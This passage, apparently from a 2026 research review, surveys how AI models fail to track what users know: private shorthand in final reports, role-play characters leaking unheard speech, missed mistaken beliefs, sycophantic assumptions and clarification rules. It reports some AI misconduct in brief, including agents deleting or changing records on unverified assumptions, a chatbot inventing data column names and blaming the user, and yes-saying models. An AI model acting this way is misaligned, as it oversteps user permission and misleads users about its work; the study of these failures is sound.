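The original request may also have been ambiguous. The prompt explains when the director can see a block, but not what the director knows. A director who had set the table would know about the hidden block and might well mean it. To test whether this affected the results, Guo and colleagues asked some models which blocks the director *knows* are on the table, rather than which ones the director can see. The rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block fell from 92% to 6%. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose it in 36% to 47% of the replies in which they had just left it off the list of blocks the director knows about.

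Those replies are hard to defend as reasonable readings of an unclear request, because a director who doesn't know that a block exists can hardly mean that one by "the largest block". Guo and colleagues would say that the model is answering a question about its own view, and they may be right. But working out what a speaker's words refer to is itself a use of perspective-taking, so a model that switches to its own view at that point has still failed, even if the extra question triggered the switch.

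The same is true of the hotel's backups. The user might want to free up space and mean the oldest backup on the whole server, so the assistant should ask before deleting anything. If it deletes the colleague's backup without asking, it matters little to the user whether the assistant ignored the user's perspective or read the request from its own.

In the other studies, a question about the other person's view can't explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues asked for the move in a separate prompt, so the 12.0% reflects either an ambiguous request or a failure to use the director's view. Prunty and colleagues gave clearer instructions, stating in one set that the user wants an item "that they can see" and in another that the user has never seen the grid before. Their results are therefore the best evidence here that models fail to use another person's perspective, though only for older models.

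In the stories about Mary and others, the awareness question appeared alongside the other questions only when Gu and colleagues added it as a reminder, so it can't have caused the original gap. The reminder also supplied an answer, whereas models given the block scenes had to produce their own. In those scenes, asking for an answer and supplying one had very different effects. To test whether this also holds for the stories, researchers would need to ask current models what Mary will do with no mention of awareness, after asking whether she is aware of the mold, and after telling them that she isn't.

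## Replies shaped by information the other person does not have

In ordinary use, an assistant mostly writes replies rather than answering questions about which blocks a director can see. When it loses track of what the user knows, some of its sentences make sense only to a reader who has the same information as the model.

### After a long task

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* describes this problem in assistants that people already use. During longer tasks, the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other AI agents it works with, into its final answer. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to treat that answer as "the user's first look at your work".

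A long task can produce this error. Suppose the user at the hotel asks the assistant why the site charged some guests twice, then goes to bed. The assistant reads the payment code and labels three possible causes H1, H2 and H3. It sends one agent to check the phone bookings (set A) and another the website bookings (set B). After two hours, the text the model is working from contains these labels dozens of times and the user's request once. Nothing in that text marks the labels as private. The user has seen none of them, because the interface hides the reasoning and collapses the progress updates once the final answer appears.

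If the model simply carries on in the same style, the user may wake up to this:

> H2 confirmed: slow gateway → retry → second charge. Keyed it on booking ID, same as earlier pass. 2 left in set B, your call.

A reply written for someone who was asleep would be closer to this:

> The site charged some guests twice because it sent their payment again whenever the card company was slow to answer. I've changed the code so that it can charge each booking only once, but the change won't take effect until the server restarts. Two guests who booked on the website still need refunds. Should I issue them?

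Everything in the short version is true, and someone who had watched the work would understand it, but the user can't tell what H2 was, what is left in set B or what they have to decide. The short version also leaves out the restart, which this user is likely to miss.

The longer version also omits details that wouldn't change what the user does next, such as the booking ID. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* likewise suggests instructing the model to keep replies short by leaving out details, rather than by compressing the writing into fragments and abbreviations. This distinction may matter more as models become terser, because the words that explain a label are easy to cut. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models.

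Anthropic reports much the same behavior as OpenAI. After many tool calls, Claude Fable 5 can write in dense shorthand full of arrows, or refer to "thinking the user never saw". Anthropic suggests telling the model that the vocabulary it built up while working is its own, not the user's. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the next version writes fewer updates during long tasks, and its final message sometimes covers only the last step.

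The Korean edition of that guide, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, adds that the model may run a command to "show" the user its output, even though the user's interface hides that output. This is a mistake about information access, since the model acts as if the user could see its screen. Anthropic suggests telling the model that only it can see the output and that anything the user needs to read has to go in the reply.

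People also give assistants instructions that depend on information the assistant does not have. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to show their instructions to a colleague who knows little about the task, because instructions that confuse the colleague will confuse the model too.

In these guides, OpenAI says its suggested prompts address behaviors it has seen in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic says its added instruction reduces the problem. The guides are good evidence that current models have this problem, but they give no figures for how often it occurs, how often it spoils a long task, or how much the instructions help.

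### Earlier evidence that models presume common ground

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) noticed a related habit in older models. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, they counted three kinds of *grounding acts*, the small moves people make to check or show that they understand each other: asking what someone meant, acknowledging what they said, and asking a follow-up question.

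The study used 300 conversations in which one person taught English, offered emotional support or asked for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message instead. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts, such as requests for clarification, in both versions. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. For instance, the human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did in their place.

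The average combines very different results. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers (11.6% of messages against 12.0%). The rates for each act and type of conversation imply nine separate reductions, which average about 73%, so the exact figure is only a rough guide.

A model could also raise its score without understanding anyone better, for example by writing "I see" more often. When Shaikh and colleagues changed the prompt to counter the problem, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It asked for clarification in only about 1%, and not where the supporters had.

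They blame part of the gap on preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate more highly. That is plausible, since a rater who sees a single reply may prefer one that proceeds with the task. But one of their comparisons, of a Mistral model before and after such training, gave mixed results. In emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, while acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%.

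The 77.5% figure is now historical. By late 2026, OpenAI describes nearly the opposite habit in GPT-6.2 Astra, which may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and stop to ask only in cases such as a destructive action or a decision the user has to make. A stated assumption can partly replace a clarifying question because the user can correct it.

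Counting only the assistant's messages also misses the evidence in what users write. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a follow-up to *Grounding Gaps*, counts both. It separates messages that build common ground from those that resolve an ambiguity or deal with a possible misunderstanding. When a user has to write "no, I meant the other form", that is evidence that the assistant assumed too much.

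### Puzzles with a partner who sees something else

Poelitz and colleagues paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1 to study how the partners built common ground while solving puzzles. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to build it from 24 pieces, many of them similar. The person played one role and GPT-4.1 played the other. In half of the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's board.

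In earlier experiments with human pairs, people checked more when they couldn't see each other's work. But here, the pairs without the shared view asked fewer clarifying questions, made fewer corrections, and solved fewer puzzles. In one exchange, a person who had just placed a piece asked GPT-4.1 whether it was right. The model correctly replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, but it went straight on to the next piece without asking what the person had done or describing the previous piece again.

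GPT-4.1 also referred to pieces by ID numbers that the people helping it could not see. The code it used to move pieces required these numbers, so it would write phrases like "the cream piece with horizontal lines (ID 18)". Many of the people began to use the numbers too, as in "put ID0 on 0,0".

Unlike "H2" in the message about double charges, these labels worked, probably because the model introduced them next to a description. But people still had to remember the numbers from one puzzle to the next, and some asked the model for a list.

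The study included no human pairs of its own, had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and tested only one model, which is now old. So it is better evidence of what these failures look like in a real exchange than of how common they are.

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play both partners in a simulated home, without human participants. The leader receives a list of every object in the room, with coordinates, and has to guide the follower to a target such as an apple. The follower perceives only objects that are within two meters and in front of it. In one run, the leader said that the apple was directly to the follower's left, when it was to the left as seen from the leader's starting position. The follower moved to its own left and hit a wall.

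In 100 tasks, the leader reached the target 35 times and the follower 17 times. Baek and colleagues blame the curse of knowledge and conclude that nearly half of the workable plans failed solely because of poor communication. The results don't support a claim that strong, because an agent with full vision and no partner reached the target in only 16 tasks, so the model had trouble just navigating the room. Luck also mattered. When Baek and colleagues reran failed tasks with twice as many steps allowed, the follower succeeded in seven more, six of them within the original limit.

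They also argue that questions from the follower prevent such failures. The follower asked 2.0 questions per successful run and 1.0 per failed run, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both kinds of run. This is only a correlation. They report no runs in which the follower couldn't ask questions, and a run that is going well may give the follower more to ask about.

The "left" mistake is still informative because the same prompt described what both partners could see, but the model wrote the leader's instruction with directions from the leader's position.

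### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

Zhang's role-play study from October 2026 measures much more precisely how hidden information gets into free speech. It also changes the task by having the model speak as a person with a limited view instead of to one.

In many games and simulations, the software keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. It passes the whole record to a language model, which writes one character's lines at a time, so the model always has more information than the character it is playing.

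In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character can reply that they were speaking Spanish, but not that they mentioned a mirror.

A reply that mentions a warehouse might be a lucky guess, so every scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. For each reply, Zhang computes

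$$D = I(\text{own fact}) - I(\text{twin's fact})$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from that version of the scene, and 0 if it names neither. Guesses favor neither version, so they cancel out when Zhang averages $D$ over both. An average of 100 percentage points would mean that every reply used the hidden fact from its own scene and none named the twin's.

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The models averaged 66.7 points when the speech was in a language other than those the record listed for the character, and 72.2 points when it was in English but the record marked it as inaudible to the character. No model scored below 45 in either case. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

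When Gemma-4-31B was asked about speech that its character couldn't hear, it answered, "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." Some replies were self-contradictory, such as "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Most of the models made this error even though they could identify what the character couldn't understand. In scenes where a model had correctly answered, in a separate prompt, that the character couldn't understand the speech, the average was 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall figure. Gu and colleagues found the same gap between identifying what a character knows and applying it with SimpleToM, but here it appears in free speech, where the model chooses what to mention.

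The average was about 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and still above 50 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, or what to do next. The hidden facts also affected decisions. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other moved their choices toward the new place by 49 to 63 points.

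Larger models weren't safer within the two families that Zhang compared by size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the figure for unknown languages rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter model. A very small model may leak less only because it makes less use of its prompt in general.

Five of the six proprietary models did far better. Zhang asked them only what the others had said, which is the question that produces the most leaks, so the open-weight averages for that question are the fair comparison:

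| Model | Character doesn't know the language | Character can't hear the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (a larger open-weight model) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

When the character could follow the speech, these models reported it about 99% of the time, so they weren't just refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the exception, dropped from 26.0 points to 3.0 at a higher reasoning setting. Reasoning helped most of the open-weight models little or not at all. Qwen3.8-27B did improve, falling from 73 to 18 points on unheard speech, but GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89 points.

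### The same rule in a different layout

Some of the good results depended on how the prompt was written. Zhang used two prompt formats for unheard speech, one with a detailed character sheet and scene record and one with a minimal record, then swapped their features one at a time.

In the minimal format, Gemma-4-31B never leaked on the direct question. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, its leakage rose to about 61 points, and on a new set of scenes the same change raised it from 0 to 96 points. The layout change barely affected Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the character sheet raised its leakage from 9 to 68 points. In every version, the record still marked the speech as inaudible.

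Two of the proprietary models were also affected. Swapping all four features (the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout and the question) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

Zhang suggests that models leak because they continue the scene as an all-knowing author would. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. When Zhang told the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked at 76 and 81 points, almost as much as when they played the character. That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Zhang studied only what the models wrote, not how they produced it.

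### Reminders, lists and removal

The simplest remedy is to state the limit more clearly. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered the average leakage score by 32.7 points compared with only listing the character's languages, but six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69 points.

Asking the model to list what the character can perceive and understand, and then to answer from the list, cut leaks by 64.7% on average. It barely affected what characters said about speech they could follow. But the method depends on the list being accurate. Gemma-4-31B kept hidden information out of its lists and then leaked almost nothing, while GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for speech in an unknown language. Six models often listed unheard speech as heard. The models in Guo and colleagues' colored-block test had a different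 problem: they listed the right blocks and then chose the wrong one.

The most reliable remedy is to remove whatever the character can't access before the model sees the scene. The software can do this because it already tracks what the character can access. If the character would still notice something, the software substitutes a description of what they would notice, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across four kinds of hidden information, this lowered the average for the 11 open-weight models from 60.7 points to zero without reducing what characters said about things they could perceive.

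Zhang also compared several methods on six of the models. The figures are again percentage points:

| Hidden information | Full scene | Full scene with a written rule | Model filters the scene first | Software filters the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 57.2 | 34.4 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 31.0 | 32.3 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Actions out of sight | 45.7 | 27.2 | 22.2 | −0.1 |
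| Private messages to others | 56.8 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

The models' own filtering seems to limit leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much that the character was allowed to know. A test that counted only leaks would have missed this loss. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese. Across the six models, the characters' use of speech they could understand fell by 28.6 points, and their use of messages they had received fell by 41.2 points.

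Deleting the hidden event without replacing it also stopped the leaks, but the characters then mentioned the part they could have noticed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the software supplied that part.

All of this requires a correct record of what each character can perceive. A game has one because its software decides who hears what.

### Speaking to someone who knows less

An assistant that has read the hotel's log should tell the user what it contains, unlike a character, who shouldn't repeat a remark they couldn't hear. If a developer applied the software filter directly and removed everything the user hadn't seen, the assistant would lose the log and couldn't tell the user that the server has been running since Monday.

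Zhang's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often assistants confuse their users. A model that never leaks information in a role-play might still write "H2 confirmed" to someone who has never heard of H2. But both tasks require the model, while writing, to keep track of what another person has seen, and several of the findings are relevant to this ability.

The effect of layout suggests that developers should test an assistant's replies in the formats the product uses, including long sessions with tool results, because good behavior in a short chat may not carry over to them. Zhang counted both leaks and permitted information. A test of assistants would likewise need to count both unexplained references and useful findings, because otherwise an assistant could score well by saying very little.

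Removal might also work if developers removed the working notes and kept the findings. One model could do the work and pass on its results in plain words, and a fresh model could write the reply from only those results and the user's messages. The fresh model couldn't refer to a label like "set B" that appeared only in the notes. Anthropic already recommends fresh agents for checking the correctness of long tasks, saying that they tend to do better than a model reviewing its own work, but this doesn't establish that they would also make replies clearer. The interface could help by recording which messages it displayed, though the record wouldn't show which ones the user read.

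When an assistant drafts a message in the user's name, it needs to consider what both the user and the recipient know. Suppose the hotel's user wants to write to the freelancer who built the site. OpenAI advises telling the model that the recipient probably lacks the user's context, so the draft should explain the double charges from the beginning. The assistant may also know things the user doesn't. If the draft includes "as I saw in Monday's log" and the user has never opened the log, the user will be sending a claim they can't explain.

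The freelancer will ask the user, not the assistant, any questions. Abbaschian argues that misunderstandings last longer when an AI system writes on someone's behalf, because this adds a step at which nobody notices the error. The assistant should tell the user what the log contains before writing as though the user had read it.

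## Missing a user's mistaken belief or unstated aim

The hotel's user asks only what the timeout should be. They don't say that they believe the server is using the new settings, or that they want to avoid disrupting guests who are halfway through a booking.

In tests where the user has a mistaken belief or an unstated aim, models often propose a good solution without identifying the user's mistake, and they are poor at guessing what real people were thinking. Some of those thoughts were impossible to guess from the conversation, so an assistant also has to know when to look something up, ask, or say that something is wrong.

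### Users who won't change their minds

In February 2026, Ruan and colleagues released SynchToM, a test built around users with mistaken beliefs. It has 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about teaching, 100 about software and 70 about cultural differences. Each case starts from an item in an older test, which supplies the true situation and the user's background. A language model then invents a mistaken belief, an ambiguous symptom, and a request that would make sense if the belief were true. It also writes ten turns of the user's actions and their results, with instructions to have the user respond to each failed attempt by trying harder in the same direction.

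The model being tested has to describe what the user believes, describe what kind of person they are (their profile), and give the correct solution. Another model scores each part against a checklist. These are the results for three of the 11 models, in percent, averaged over the four subjects:

| Model | Belief: no history | Belief: ten turns | Profile: no history | Profile: ten turns | Solution: no history | Solution: ten turns |
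|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 65.9 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 28.8 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 62.8 |

The history raised the solution scores by 20 to 27 points but the belief scores by only 5 to 9. Ruan and colleagues conclude that solving a user's problem doesn't guarantee an accurate understanding of the user's belief. This gap may be partly because, in the histories they built, the results of the user's actions depend on the true state. Each failed attempt is therefore also evidence about the real cause, and a model can use it to find the fault without considering the user. For example, anyone who reads about three failed edits at the hotel might suspect that the timeout isn't the problem.

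The test also asks directly for the user's belief, so the scores don't show whether models would notice the mistake unprompted.

The scoring is rough, so small differences between models mean little. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored a sample, they matched the original judge exactly on 71% to 72% of the belief scores but on only about half of the solution scores. At least 88% of their scores were within one point of the judge's.

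### Sharing the user's mistake

The conversation with the cook using sesame paste is one of these cases. When heat and stirring fail, the cook adds soy sauce because the broth looks watery. In the ninth turn, they whisk a little paste in a small bowl, where it turns smooth. They take this as proof the method works, try it in the main pot and ruin the soup.

InternLM-3 correctly wrote that the cook expected heat and stirring to dissolve the paste, but it accepted the plan and looked for an ingredient that would make it work. GPT-5 traced the plan to the cook's experience with miso and bouillon and explained why the small bowl had misled them. It told the cook to make a proper broth first and separately mix some of it with the paste, and it gave quantities for a sesame-flavored soup.

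InternLM-3 described the cook's belief about how to dissolve the paste, while GPT-5 identified the underlying belief about what the paste is for. An assistant can describe a user's reasoning accurately and still make the same underlying mistake.

### Giving the model the right belief

To see whether understanding the user leads to better solutions, Ruan and colleagues gave three models the user's true belief, or a belief and profile taken from a different case. These are the solution scores, again averaged over the four subjects:

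| Model | History | Nothing added | True belief | Another user's belief and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 48.2 | 55.7 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ten turns | 68.6 | 74.1 | 67.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | None | 37.9 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Ten turns | 68.3 | 69.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.0 | 29.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ten turns | 52.4 | 56.5 | 47.0 |

Giving each model the user's actual belief improved its solutions on average, so misreading the user causes some bad solutions. But it can't cause most of them, because Gemini 3 Pro still missed about a quarter of the solution checklist when it had that belief and ten turns of history.

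The harm from the wrong belief is harder to interpret. A belief from another case may be irrelevant to the problem, like a note about soup in a request to debug code, and any irrelevant text might confuse a model. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant is slightly wrong about what its user believes, which is probably the more common error.

Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on histories from a separate set of 6,522 cases, rewarding it for correct beliefs, profiles and solutions. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points. The biggest gain was on cultural differences, which the training data didn't cover. But its profile scores fell in three of the four subjects, and without any history its solution score on cultural differences dropped from 23.8 to 13.6.

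In another experiment, Qwen3-8B received the best description of the user from three models. Its solution score rose by 12 points on cultural differences and by less than two points elsewhere with ten turns of history. However, the judge chose the best description using the checklist of correct answers, which no assistant would have.

### Real questions that ask for the wrong thing

Programmers call it an XY problem when someone wants X, decides that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. The hotel's user, for example, wants working pages but asks about the timeout. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 such questions. Most are synthetic, but 1,741 come from Stack Overflow and related question-and-answer sites, where people had replied to them. In one synthetic question, a baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it slides because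 the cupcakes are still warm.

These are the results for the Stack Overflow questions, in percent:

| Replies from | Include a solution for the real aim | Focus mainly on that aim | Identify the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 41 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 40 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 36 | 47 |
| People | 67 | 55 | 79 |

GPT-5 mentioned a suitable solution slightly more often than people did, but was less likely to make that solution the focus of its reply. A user in a hurry might try the first suggestion and never reach the useful one.

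The comparison favors people. Yerukola and colleagues chose threads where someone had used the phrase "XY problem", so at least one person in each had spotted the mistake. The models also saw rewritten questions that focused on the stated request. The true gap between people and models is probably smaller, though nobody has measured it on questions chosen without looking at the replies.

When choosing between two ready-made replies, the models picked the one that addressed the real aim in 56% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions. They were less likely to write such a reply themselves. As with the true beliefs in SynchToM, telling the models both the stated request and the real aim solved only part of the problem. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro then focused on the real aim as much as people did, and only on the questions from Stack Overflow and its sister sites.

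A mistake is easier to catch when the user states it and a record contradicts it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests such as deleting a folder that the user says is empty but whose record shows one item. The 27 older agents that reliably acted when the claim was true went ahead in an average of 28% of runs when it was false, compared with 67% when the user left the claim out. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on a false claim.

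The user's false statement therefore made the agents safer, because it gave them something to compare with the record. The user in the hotel example makes no such statement. When no record settles the matter, a confident false claim can instead mislead a model. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, a 2026 study of false claims built into users' questions, found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2% to 11%, but that models still agreed with a false claim more often when the question assumed it more strongly.

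### What real users were thinking

To learn what actual users have in mind, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks of their own choosing. While chatting, the participants noted why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. They wrote 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations with 20 models, none of which could see the notes.

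GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then read the conversations and guessed what the notes said. A model judge scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the notes. The guesses averaged 2.93 for the reasons behind messages and 2.54 for reactions to replies, both between "minimal" and "partial" overlap.

Some of the low scores matter less than others. One user, who was trying to balance university, work and hobbies, mentioned that people at home kept interrupting them. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the user wanted advice about the interruptions. The user wrote in their note that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another obstacle. The guess scored 1 out of 5, but an assistant that acted on it would have given useful advice.

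In other cases, the wrong guess would have led to a worse reply. After a chatbot explained the switches on a motorcycle, a learner asked, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took this as asking whether the licence test covers the switches, but the learner's note was about avoiding arrest and accidents while learning alone.

Jin and colleagues also had the three models predict what each user would write next. On a scale from 0 to 100, the predictions scored 21.6 without the notes and 30.6 with them. One user privately found a long Paris itinerary overwhelming. Without that note, the models expected the user to give travel dates, name some interests or ask about the best time to visit. With it, they predicted that the user would ask for a shorter list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do.

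The notes sometimes misled the models, because people don't say everything they think. A user learning the piano noted that a reply had too many bullet points. Given the notes, Gemini predicted that the user would complain about the formatting, but the user accepted the chatbot's realistic timetable and steered the advice back to classical music and jazz.

Users also left much of their dissatisfaction unsaid. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations. They then used the notes to write better replies and trained a small model on those replies. The model won 48.1% of comparisons on a general test of helpfulness, against 43.6% for a version trained on what users had said openly. Part of the gain may be due to quantity, since the notes supplied more than twice as many examples.

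### What the conversation doesn't contain

One participant asked a chatbot for a three-day workout plan, and it added advice on nutrition, cardio and recovery. The participant's next message asked for a five-day diet plan, which suggests that they had welcomed the nutrition advice, and Gemini guessed that they were satisfied. But the participant had written, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition."

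It is hard to see how any assistant could have inferred that, since another person might have sent exactly the same messages and been delighted. If 60% of people who send those messages are pleased and 40% are annoyed, no method can predict the reaction correctly more than 60% of the time from the messages alone. This limit applies even to an assistant that uses Bayes' rule perfectly, because the conversation doesn't contain the evidence it would need.

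The scores in *ThoughtTrace* don't show how close the models are to this limit, because Jin and colleagues compared the guesses with the users' own notes, not with what another person could have guessed. The notes are also imperfect, since they contain only thoughts that users were aware of, and writing down a reaction may sharpen it.

People do set a high standard in conversations where they can see more of the evidence. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *RecToM*, used 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. They wrote 20,524 questions about what each person wanted, believed and intended, and about what would happen next. Five older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered with and without step-by-step reasoning:

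| Question | Models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person likely to watch the film? | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| What does the recommender think this person's attitude to the film is? | 68.7% | 96.8% |
| What is this person's general intention in this message? | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| What is their specific intention? | 28.2% | 59.9% |
| What will the recommender do next? | 20.5% | 87.4% |
| Would this be an effective next step for the recommender? | 34.8% | 96.4% |

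The scores can't be compared directly from row to row, because some questions have two options and others have up to 16, several of which may be right. But the models scored far below people on every question, including those where people found the answer obvious. Telling the models to reason step by step made little consistent difference.

The last row is below the 50% that guessing would give. The models answered "yes" to about 93% of these questions, whether or not "yes" was correct. Li and colleagues attribute this to a desire to please. But a general habit of answering "yes" would produce the same numbers, and the models weren't talking to either person in the conversation. Whichever explanation is right, a recommender that approves of nearly every plan can't use what it has learned about the person to choose between plans.

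### Comfort that the user may not want

An assistant can also read too much into a request. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear. They gave models requests for personal advice and asked what the writer was probably like. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. On one set of forum posts, all by people who were in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

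People are less likely to expect emotional support from an AI than from another person. On questions phrased to invite reassurance, 94% of responses said that someone asking a person mainly wanted encouragement or empathy. When participants imagined asking an AI the same questions, 58% expected that kind of support. For the forum posts, the figures were 68% and 54%.

Even for an AI, more than half of the responses favored emotional support over information. Also, one group was asked what the writer was *seeking* and the other what they would *expect*, and someone might want comfort without expecting it from a machine. In a further comparison with more similar wording, people again wanted more information and practical help from an AI, which supports the main finding. That finding shows that the models assumed a need for reassurance too often, but not that the assumption was usually wrong.

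A model's assumptions about the user seem to affect its replies. Cheng and colleagues found patterns of activity in two Llama models that matched assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support". Weakening those patterns made the models' replies less flattering but did little to make the models correct false beliefs about cancer, probably because that also requires medical knowledge.

Asking a model to write down its assumptions before replying sometimes made the reply more flattering. Guo and colleagues saw a similar side effect with the colored blocks, where asking about the director's view changed which block a model chose. Writing down a guess about the user can lead a model to act on it.

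### Looking, asking and correcting

An assistant needs a way to decide when a guess is good enough to act on. Zhao and colleagues propose a rule for actions a user has requested. For each claim the action depends on, the assistant must have seen that it is true, have the user's answer about it, or tell the user it is unsure while the action can still be undone.

They tested this with requests such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations are in that name. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never canceled one if the search listed or counted both. If the search returned only the first and gave no sign of another, the models canceled it in 93% to 100% of runs. These models are careful once they have a reason for doubt. In the hotel example, that reason is in the log, so the assistant has to open the log to find it.

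An assistant should usually look for information with its tools before asking the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its model to ask one short question about what the user intends, and never about data its tools can retrieve.

It makes more sense to ask about aims, because no log records them. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by about 8 when the background is unclear. But asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask useful questions about software tasks did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. One *ThoughtTrace* user, who wanted help with anxiety, eventually asked why the chatbot kept asking questions instead of offering solutions.

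A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, $H$ the harm if it acts on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,H > c$$

With $p = 0.98$, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would do more than 50 times as much harm as the inconvenience of the question. Choosing the wrong tone for an email probably does less harm than that, so the assistant can guess and let the user correct it. Deleting the wrong backup does far more, so the assistant should ask first.

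The weak point is that the assistant has to estimate $p$. The 0.98 in the server example fell to 0.77 under slightly different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues require the assistant to look or ask no matter how unlikely a mix-up seems. That is safer for actions that can't be undone, but it would be tiresome for everyday drafting.

The assistant also has to ask a question whose answer will distinguish between the possibilities. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models made 14 account changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the customers, and none followed one that did.

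The assistant can correct the user by mentioning Monday's start, even if it isn't sure that the user thinks the edits took effect. It should also say when it read the log, in case the user knows about a more recent restart.

The assistant needs the same evidence when the user says the assistant is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after someone falsely tells them it is broken. Checking the work first protects against this, while giving in to the complaint would confirm the user's false belief and damage the work.

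Users can be wrong about what the assistant can do, and only the assistant may be able to correct them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that couldn't open web pages. In 221 of them, the user seemed to think it could, but the chatbot explicitly mentioned a limit on its abilities in only about a quarter of these. In one conversation, it wrote code for a dataset it had never seen and invented the column names. When the code failed, it told the user to check the data. Many current assistants can open links, but the same problem can arise with any page or file they fail to load.

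For the hotel, a good reply might be:

> The server last started on Monday, before your changes, so it's still using the old timeout. A restart would apply them, but it could interrupt anyone booking right now. Should the restart happen now or tonight?

The first sentence corrects the false belief without mentioning it. The question lets the user protect the guests, even if the assistant never guessed that the user wanted to.

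## Methods that make a model reason from the user's position

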